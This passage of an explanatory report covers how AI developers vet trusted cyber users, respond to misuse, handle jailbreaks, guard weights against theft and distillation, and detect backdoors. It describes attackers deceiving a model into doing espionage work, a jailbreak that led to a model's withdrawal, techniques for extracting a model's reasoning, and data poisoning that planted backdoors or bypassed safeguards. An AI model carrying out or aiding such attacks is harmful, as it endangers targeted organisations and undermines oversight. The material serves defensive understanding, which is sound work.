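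Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply for it, including independent researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source software and people who hunt for bugs for rewards. Penetration testing requires Red Team Access, which only organisations can get. Higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter checks on identity and security.

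A summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), adds that members with Defense Access have until 15 December to adopt a phishing-resistant login method and stop using access keys. Ending the use of access keys addresses a known weakness, since the hacktivist and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate described earlier both used stolen keys.

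Members must also accept data retention, apart from the temporary exceptions described earlier. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade: security specialists accept closer monitoring in exchange for models without filters. The closer monitoring makes sense because approved users can do more damage than ordinary ones.

Mythos 5.2, the current version, is available only through this programme and a similar one for life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Restricting one model isn't enough, because the models on general sale keep improving. On the cybersecurity benchmark CyScenarioBench, the publicly available Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, the restricted model released in September, scores 61.7%. The verification programme therefore also controls who can use Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards.

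### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's equivalent began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products. Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan and protect their account with a physical security key before the identity check can start. The company Persona then checks their identity using a government identity document and signals such as the condition of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations apply through an administrator and may have to describe their security work and how they plan to use the models.

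OpenAI then considers identity, risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. The tiers in late November 2026 were as follows.

| Tier | Who can get it | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | Normal safeguards, which still allow work such as reviewing and repairing one's own code |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, for tasks such as analysing malicious software; GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its normal safeguards |
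| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra as well, and use of the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Daybreak Red with separate approval | Businesses that OpenAI approves for this model | Use of GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model |

After approval, an administrator must still switch Daybreak on for particular people or projects, and users must select it for the relevant work. These steps limit what an intruder could do with an ordinary employee's account.

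OpenAI forbids some conduct in every tier. Nobody may use Daybreak against systems they neither own nor have explicit permission to test. Customers may not resell their access, pass other people's requests through it or build it into a product for outsiders. Vetting reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them, because the system still refuses approved users' requests when they look malicious or are too ambiguous. OpenAI invites users to contact support if the system blocks clearly defensive work.

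### What an identity check establishes

An identity check connects an account to a real person. This deters some offenders, because police could trace them and a banned user cannot return under another invented name. It is particularly difficult for anyone who uses many fake accounts, as Zhipu did with 273, since each would need its own convincing identity. But an intelligence service may be able to supply genuine documents for people who don't exist.

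The check provides little evidence of intent. A qualified penetration tester can have a clean record and still plan to rob a client, or decide to do so a year later. Questions about the applicant's work help somewhat, but the answers are self-reported. Often the only difference between a penetration test and a crime is whether the network's owner agreed to it, and the check can't establish that either.

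A thief can also take over an account after its owner has passed the check. OpenAI therefore began requiring individual members to use hardware passkeys in September 2026, and gave existing members until 1 October to comply. A hardware passkey is a secret code stored on a physical device. The device uses the code to answer a new challenge at each login without revealing it, so a fraudulent login page obtains nothing that a thief could reuse. OpenAI does not accept passkeys saved on a phone or in a password manager for this purpose, because the code must never leave the device. Malicious software on the owner's computer could still send requests once the owner has signed in.

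A passkey also doesn't stop the owner from renting out the account, because the verified owner can log in and submit requests that somebody else wrote. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from internet addresses that the customer has registered. This makes sharing less convenient, but a dishonest customer could still forward other people's requests from a registered address. To detect this, the developer has to look for changes in how the account is used, with the methods described earlier.

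Checks can go wrong. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, withdrew Daybreak Blue from the individuals affected and asked them to apply again. Checks also verify only what the developer designed them to verify. When the June export controls barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it had to cut off all users.

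### Who chooses the trusted users

Anthropic and OpenAI now largely decide which defenders get the most capable tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm that gets a better model earlier may find flaws and build products that its rivals can't. The developers also have a commercial interest, because selective access lets them sell a model that they consider too dangerous to release openly.

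The American government also influences who gets access. In June it let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5, and the commerce secretary wrote that the model could be released to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations first, while it negotiated over its other partners. In September Anthropic again limited a new model, Mythos 5.1, to American organisations initially, and it chose the first participants in the life sciences programme with the government. Government involvement makes the choice less of a private commercial decision, but organisations in other countries, such as hospitals, have no say in it.

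Defenders outside the US have been at a disadvantage from the start. The first 50 or so Glasswing partners were mostly US companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). The June expansion improved the balance, and since October security teams have been able to apply for Mythos through the verification programme. But Daybreak is still unavailable in some regions. On 30 November Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted US public bodies through a cloud service built for government work.

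Small organisations can also miss out when only a few members get access. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, or at most 0.1% of that number. The choice of members was defensible, because repairing one widely used program protects everyone who runs it. But a local water company with old, unusual equipment benefits little from repairs to software it doesn't use.

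Developers can reach more defenders by giving them a model's results without access to the model itself. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs. Security companies are also building it into their own products. In both cases, customers receive a list of flaws and repairs but cannot ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. The developer still has to make sure that customers scan only their own code, because an attacker could use a list of flaws in someone else's.

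Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, and in October it began offering open-source projects free scans. These offers reach people who could never have negotiated a Glasswing membership, but they don't provide staff to deal with the flaws a scan finds. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and someone still has to check each reported flaw, test the repair and get users to install it. Anthropic considers that work, rather than finding flaws, to be the bottleneck.

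## What do developers do once they find misuse or a failed safeguard?

When a developer confirms that someone is misusing its model, it can close the account, and may also try to identify the user, warn the people they attacked and make the same conduct easier to catch. A failed safeguard needs a different response, because there may be no offender to ban. If a tester finds a jailbreak that nobody has used for harm, the developer has to judge how dangerous it is, repair the safeguard and decide whether to keep the model available in the meantime.

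### From the first warning to a closed case

Investigators first need to know how large an operation is. The French advertising agency's roughly 70 fabricated news sites looked independent, but Anthropic found that they all ran on the same hosting setup and traced them to a single Claude account. Several had also published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other.

Investigators then try to identify who is behind the operation. The users behind three Iranian propaganda operations disguised their location and registered with foreign phone numbers, but they named their institutions in conversations with Claude and had it write documents with official branding. The evidence is often weaker. In a Chinese operation to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria, Anthropic concluded only with low confidence that the user was a contractor for state security rather than an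 officer.

A developer can ban an account on evidence that would not satisfy a court. To refer the case to the police, it has to preserve the relevant conversations. Anthropic normally deletes conversations with its strongest models after 30 days, so conversations from the early part of a long operation may be gone by the time investigators recognise the operation.

Victims who learn of a break-in can replace stolen passwords and look for anything the intruder left behind. The developer can also help others by sharing indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and domain names that organisations can search for in their own records. For a propaganda operation, the useful traces are websites and social media accounts. Anthropic cannot see what happens to propaganda after Claude produces it, so it relies on social media companies to act on their platforms.

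Developers both send and receive warnings about misuse. For example, Anthropic found a propaganda operation in Kenya after OpenAI shared a tip about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform.

The developer can then use what it learned to improve detection. An offender can change a name and email address in minutes but may keep the same working habits. The Kenyan operator, for example, asked for batches of exactly 50 posts. After closing that account, Anthropic built detection based on the operation's behaviour, which could help it recognise the same person under another name.

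### What a ban achieves and why offenders return

A ban immediately ends the user's access, and it is most useful before an operation has reached anyone. The French agency's network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little visible engagement. The low engagement is weak evidence that the ban prevented harm, because Anthropic also found that influence operations often fail to reach a real audience.

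Banning a user does not remove what they have already made. One person in Bangladesh used Claude to mass-produce fake political news and other software to schedule the resulting videos on YouTube a month ahead, so videos could still appear after the ban. The person had rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expected further attempts.

Some offenders use stolen access keys instead of their own accounts. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties used software that switched between stolen keys and mixed the hacktivist's requests with those of the keys' owners. Cancelling a stolen key interrupts its owner's service and may not stop the attacker, who can switch to another key.

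Criminals also trade in stolen access. In one scheme, a fake intermediary offered cheap access to AI models and got customers to install software that stole their login details. Even after a customer reset the account, the software was still on the computer and could capture the new login.

A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked AI companies directly. It broke into an AI vendor's testing system, stole the vendor's keys and used them to run its next attacks. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. According to Anthropic, every attempt failed.

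How much a ban hinders another attempt depends on how hard it is to replace the lost access. This may be hard for someone who needs a new verified identity but very easy for someone with a supply of stolen API keys. The offender can also switch to another company's model or to an open-weight one, where the ban has no effect.

### The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. It disclosed the case on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

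The attackers deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for. They chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including finding vulnerabilities, testing stolen passwords and sorting the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, which slowed the attackers down because they had to check its results.

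Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Banning accounts early limits the damage but can alert the remaining attackers. Waiting lets investigators observe more, but the attackers can keep harming victims in the meantime. Anthropic also notified authorities, industry partners and, "where appropriate", affected organisations. It improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

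Outsiders could confirm very little of this. Critics objected that Anthropic had published no internet addresses, domain names, samples of malicious software or other traces that defenders could look for. Established security companies usually include such details when they report on an attacker. Anthropic also named no victims and did not set out its evidence that the Chinese state was responsible.

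Some of these omissions may have had good reasons. Victims often want privacy, and the attackers relied mostly on freely available security tools, so samples of their software would have done little to help identify them. But internet addresses could still have helped other organisations check whether they had been targets.

The lack of checkable detail mattered because only Anthropic had the records needed to catch an error in its public summary. Anthropic originally gave the speed of the attack as thousands of requests per second. The next day, it changed this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

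Anthropic also used the case to recommend AI for cyber defence, a service it sells. That gives it a commercial interest in how people understand the attack. A victim or government with its own records could confirm Anthropic's account, though.

### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives more details that outsiders can check about the suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, the data theft and extortion collective. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. The operator used keys from this search and a parallel one to get into most of the organisations they are known to have breached.

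The attackers took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. In another case, an attacker started with one developer's stolen login token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later.

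During several break-ins the attackers also stole keys to AI services. They used the key mentioned earlier for roughly three weeks. It helped them break into a French retail chain, continue attacking a non-profit organisation and work on an online shop for stolen payment cards, all at the key owner's expense.

Three weeks is a long time for attackers who can take over a network in hours. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers' systems and never breached its own. But Anthropic processed the requests made with the stolen keys, so both it and its customers had a chance to notice the change in use. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, added measures to detect the attackers if they returned, and worked with authorities, industry partners and victims to repair the damage.

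This time Anthropic published internet addresses the attackers used, identifiers of their Telegram groups, and places where they stored stolen data. A company that finds one of the addresses in its records can investigate a possible break-in. A match would support Anthropic's account of the attack but would not show that Claude did the work or that the attackers belonged to ShinyHunters.

Outside research supports Anthropic's general account. Büyükkaya, writing for the security company EclecticIQ, found that ShinyHunters extorts companies over stolen customer data and targets engineers' accounts, probably to reach other companies through their suppliers. That research does not cover the stolen AI key. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeated Anthropic's main findings without independently confirming them. Because Anthropic did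 not name the victims, outsiders cannot easily match its account to known thefts.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The largest response to a failed safeguard so far began with a report from Amazon, an Anthropic partner. Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day, according to sources familiar with Amazon cited by Fortune (2026).

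The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. Officials told Axios that they spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to cooperate and that the government acted reluctantly (Fortune, 2026). But an Anthropic source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, with no details of the threat (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

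At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals from access to Fable 5. The ban applied even to the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone by about 10 p.m.

Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter attributed the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to the risk of use by foreign military intelligence. Lutnick restored some partners' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June but reserved the right to change the list of partners at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models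 on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### The legal basis

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia.

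The law firm considers the risk plausible, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but it found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person worldwide. The department had also never before treated remote use of a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that using cloud software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code.

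Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar objection. A Fable user receives answers but never sees the model's weights or source code. The government could reply that a foreign company might collect enough answers to copy the model by distillation. The essay disputes this because export rules already exempt a comparable case. Giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program does not count as an export, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it.

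A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Members of Congress had already written to Lutnick, calling the order an apparently significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July the department's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

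### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Amazon's researchers had used it to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to get code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested could produce the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

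Anthropic's tests are good evidence that existing models could produce the particular results in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what the technique might have produced from Fable 5 if other people had used it or applied it to other software. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back. Its 12 June statement mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known vulnerabilities, and on 30 June it acknowledged the exploit demonstration.

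Anthropic says it added a classifier before Fable 5 returned, and that this classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both "extraordinarily strong". If so, part of the government thought well of even the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers got past.

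The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department lifted the export controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. These included giving government evaluators earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and telling officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. Lifting the controls therefore does not show that the government accepted Anthropic's view of the danger.

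Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be transparent and set out in law. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, almost all new releases would stop, because no company can prevent such jailbreaks completely.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle partly because developers and officials had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

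An assessor scores the jailbreak on four factors and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

| Factor | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with existing tools | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes skill and many attempts | It works almost at once with little skill |
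| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Otherwise the assessor can raise the provisional level, for example if the developer cannot repair the problem soon, but cannot lower it. Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and it set up a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5.

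Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before any other tool could would have been severe. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would get CJS-0. The Amazon jailbreak would probably also get CJS-0, since Anthropic found that weaker models produced the same results.

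That makes the choice of comparison very important. Officials might reject a comparison with a model that few attackers can use, or doubt a score a developer gives its own product. The comparison also shifts as AI improves. If many public models could write dangerous exploits, a jailbreak that got the same exploits from a new model would score zero, even though attackers could do more damage than before. The scale can help a developer decide which repairs are urgent, but a government worried about the total danger from AI would also need to know how much harm existing models make possible.

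## How are models protected from theft, copying and tampering?

Bans and better classifiers do not help once an offender has stolen the weights and runs the model elsewhere. A rival can also build a similar model from the original's answers without seeing the weights. Someone who gets into the training process can secretly change how the model behaves. Weight theft is not a concern for open-weight models because their weights are already public.

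### Keeping the weights from being stolen

Weights are computer files, and developers protect them partly as they would any valuable file. They keep few copies, let few employees read them and encrypt them in storage, so a stolen disk is useless without the key.

The size of a model's files also makes them harder to steal. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy that in about 27 minutes. If the developer let only one gigabyte an hour leave the machines that hold the weights, copying them would take about 83 days, which gives monitoring systems much longer to detect the theft. Such a limit can be practical because a model's written answers are tiny compared with its weights. But thieves could shorten the theft by compressing the weights first, or avoid the limit by carrying out a disk, so the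 developer has to guard the building too.

Insiders are harder to stop than hackers because they may already have access to the model's weights. Developers can check employees' backgrounds, record what they open and require a second person to approve any copying of the weights. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA to counter foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

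Encryption in storage doesn't protect the weights while the model is running, because the chips must decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during this time. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software that is about to run and signs it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. A separate server checks the fingerprint and sends the decryption key only if the software is an approved version. The chip then decrypts the weights in a protected area that even the machine's administrators cannot read. A flaw in the chip or in the approved software could still expose the weights.

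### How secure the leading developers are

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out five security levels. Each level describes the attackers a developer could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
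| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Some developers have used these levels in their own plans. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, one of twelve such policies covered by METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has recommended security from about level 2 to about level 4, depending on what a model can do. This does not show what security the company has put in place.

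The most recent evidence puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter, whom the Financial Times cited on 4 December. The sources are anonymous, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places frontier AI companies at roughly level 3.

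If these ratings are right, the companies can keep out most criminals but not a determined intelligence service. A state can also shield its hackers from punishment, so the companies have to prevent the theft itself.

ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) reported that reaching a higher level of security could be very expensive for the companies. It would probably also slow research, since researchers who study and improve a model need to work with its weights.

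Outsiders can also gain unauthorised access to a model without stealing its weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. A developer can at least cut off such users, which it can't do to someone who has stolen the weights.

### How answers become training data

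A company that distils a model starts with a large set of tasks, such as programming problems. It sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher, then stores the answers and discards the bad ones. It trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest by reducing a quantity called the loss:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

Here *x* is the task, *yₜ* is the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability the student gives that token after seeing the task and the earlier tokens. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10%, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss, compared with about 0.2 at 80%. Training on millions of answers makes the student more likely to respond as the teacher would.

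Many companies distill their own models, or other companies' models with permission. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as a cheap way to transfer abilities from a large model to a small one with little loss of performance.

Reasoning transcripts are especially useful for training a student model because they show how to work out an answer. Developers can also use the teacher model to grade the student's answers and filter its training data, as Zhipu did with Claude, according to Anthropic.

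Some companies get a model's answers indirectly. The Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. Anthropic also found that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the exchanges for training. Moonshot's customers thought the answers came from its model, Kimi.

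Forwarding the requests exposed those customers' secrets to an American company. One user, who Anthropic believes is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were asking Kimi to analyse camera footage of a person under surveillance. DeepSeek forwarded requests containing working login details for a Russian government database.

### The campaign attributed to Alibaba

Anthropic attributes the largest distillation attack it has measured to operators affiliated with Alibaba. It counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 between May and July 2026. At the peak, the operators used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to generate nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic says they collected Claude's reasoning and used it to help train Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models.

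Anthropic had given a lower figure in a June letter to US senators, where it accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of conducting nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The two periods overlap, so the totals should not be added.

Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment on the June accusation when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). It also did not respond in September, when American agencies repeated the accusation.

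Anthropic gave totals for four other Chinese companies as well.

| Company | Exchanges counted | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals can mislead because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's.

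On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies allege that Moonshot alone used 18 American models, including Fable 5. The advisory supports Anthropic's account but may not independently confirm it, since the agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' own records.

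### What gives a campaign away

The accounts used for distillation often use false identities, disposable email addresses and stolen or virtual payment cards. Many belong to proxy services, which resell access to people in countries where the developer does not offer its models. The advisory also describes single accounts used from many internet addresses, and traffic that automatically switches to another channel when the developer blocks one.

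The number of requests per account is a poor guide to misuse on its own. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, each account averaged about 850 exchanges a day, which is a lot for one person but possible for a business running AI agents. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, which an ordinary user could easily send.

Similarities between accounts are more revealing. Anthropic says Alibaba's system added the same instruction to every request. One customer might reasonably do that, but thousands of supposedly unrelated customers are unlikely to choose the same wording.

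Proxy services make attribution harder because they mix several organisations' traffic. Anthropic found that some of the accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Some proxy customers may only want to use Claude, so finding a proxy account does not prove distillation.

### Countermeasures against distillation

Anthropic tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against the whole network at once. It has trained classifiers to recognise attempts to extract Claude's abilities. When it suspects an account of reselling access or operating from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity and ban the account if the user doesn't provide it.

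Other measures make the answers less useful to someone trying to copy the model. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Fable 5.1 also encrypts the full reasoning and stops new API accounts from changing the conversation that came before it, which had been a common way to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. These measures also make it harder for honest developers to learn how the model reached a wrong answer.

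Copiers keep looking for ways around such measures. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Anthropic's research found that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so a ban after millions of exchanges may come too late.

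The September advisory suggests a more controversial measure: subtly altering answers to suspected copiers without telling them. This could spoil their training data, and they might not notice until much later. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that wrongly suspected customers would also get worse answers without knowing it. Customers whose requests are refused can complain or use another model, but those who receive subtly faulty code may put it into a product. Since most early warnings are likely to be false, a developer would need strong evidence before doing this.

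### Ordinary competition or a security threat

China's government rejects the accusations. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that American companies have distilled Chinese models. The ministry accused the United States of double standards and of trying to protect a monopoly, and threatened countermeasures. Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, told Chen and Zhang that the accusations were meant to hold back China's progress.

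American AI companies are also in an awkward position to object to distillation. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for allegedly training on copyrighted work without permission. Someone who sees distillation as ordinary competition could argue that a company which learned from other people's writing should accept that others will learn from its model's output. On this view, copying a model against its developer's terms is at most a breach of contract, for which the developer can sue.

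The main argument for treating distillation as a security threat is Anthropic's point about missing safeguards, described earlier. Anthropic also reports from its own research that distillation helped models gain biological and hacking abilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. This is plausible because general reasoning is useful for almost any task, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adds that distillation lets Chinese developers keep up just as AI may begin to speed up AI research (CNAS, 2026).

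The fraud is easier to judge than the distillation. A company may learn from a rival's product, but that does not entitle it to use stolen payment cards or other customers' access keys. In its statement, the Chinese ministry defends distillation but does not address the allegations of fraud. Fraud alone does not make the resulting model a security threat. The threat depends on what the model can do and what safeguards its developer adds, and a company could release an equally dangerous model without copying anyone.

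The extent of the Chinese government's involvement is also uncertain. The advisory says that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but it does not say that the government ordered them.

In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly Chinese actors of large-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare, a law and national security publication, doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories. Anthropic's counts for Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all come from the following months, so the memo did not stop their distillation.

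### Backdoors and secret loyalties

An attacker who tampers with a model changes it to serve someone else's purposes while its owner still has it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which gives it harmful behaviour. Developers can often detect sabotage with ordinary performance tests.

A backdoor is a form of subversion in which a model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a particular phrase. For example, a coding model could write secure software for everyone except one contractor, whose name is the trigger. Testers are unlikely to find the backdoor unless they happen to use that name.

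A model with a secret loyalty would look for ways to advance an attacker's interests in many situations, without needing a trigger, and might hide this from testers. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the necessary abilities, but models may soon gain them.

Attackers can plant a backdoor by putting harmful examples in the training data, which is called data poisoning. Souly and colleagues found that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number needed stayed about the same even though the larger models trained on much more data. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish when the input contained the trigger, so the result does not show that 250 documents could create a secret loyalty.

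Spot checks are inadequate for finding malicious documents in training data. If 250 of a billion training documents were malicious, inspectors who examined a random million would have only about a 22% chance of seeing even one.

Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Banerjee and Aarne report that the text let users get past R1's safeguards.

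### How a developer could expose tampering

Developers can sign finished weights by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, and signing it with a secret key. Anyone about to run the model can recompute the hash and check it against the signature. This shows whether the weights have changed since signing, but a developer can unknowingly sign a model that already has a backdoor.

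To find earlier tampering, investigators need reliable records of who changed the code, data and weights. An intruder may try to erase those records, so each log entry can include a hash of everything before it:

*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ*₋₁, *entryₙ*)

Here *H* is the hash function and *hₙ* is the hash after entry *n*. If someone alters or deletes an old entry, every later hash stops matching. The developer must keep copies of recent hashes somewhere an intruder can't reach, or the intruder could recalculate the whole chain.

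In a controlled build, training runs only on locked-down machines, with code and data that the developer has approved and recorded. Auditors can then check whether the model came from that code and data. They could also repeat part of the training and compare the results, although large training runs are expensive and rarely produce exactly the same numbers twice.

The table shows how these measures would work against different kinds of tampering.

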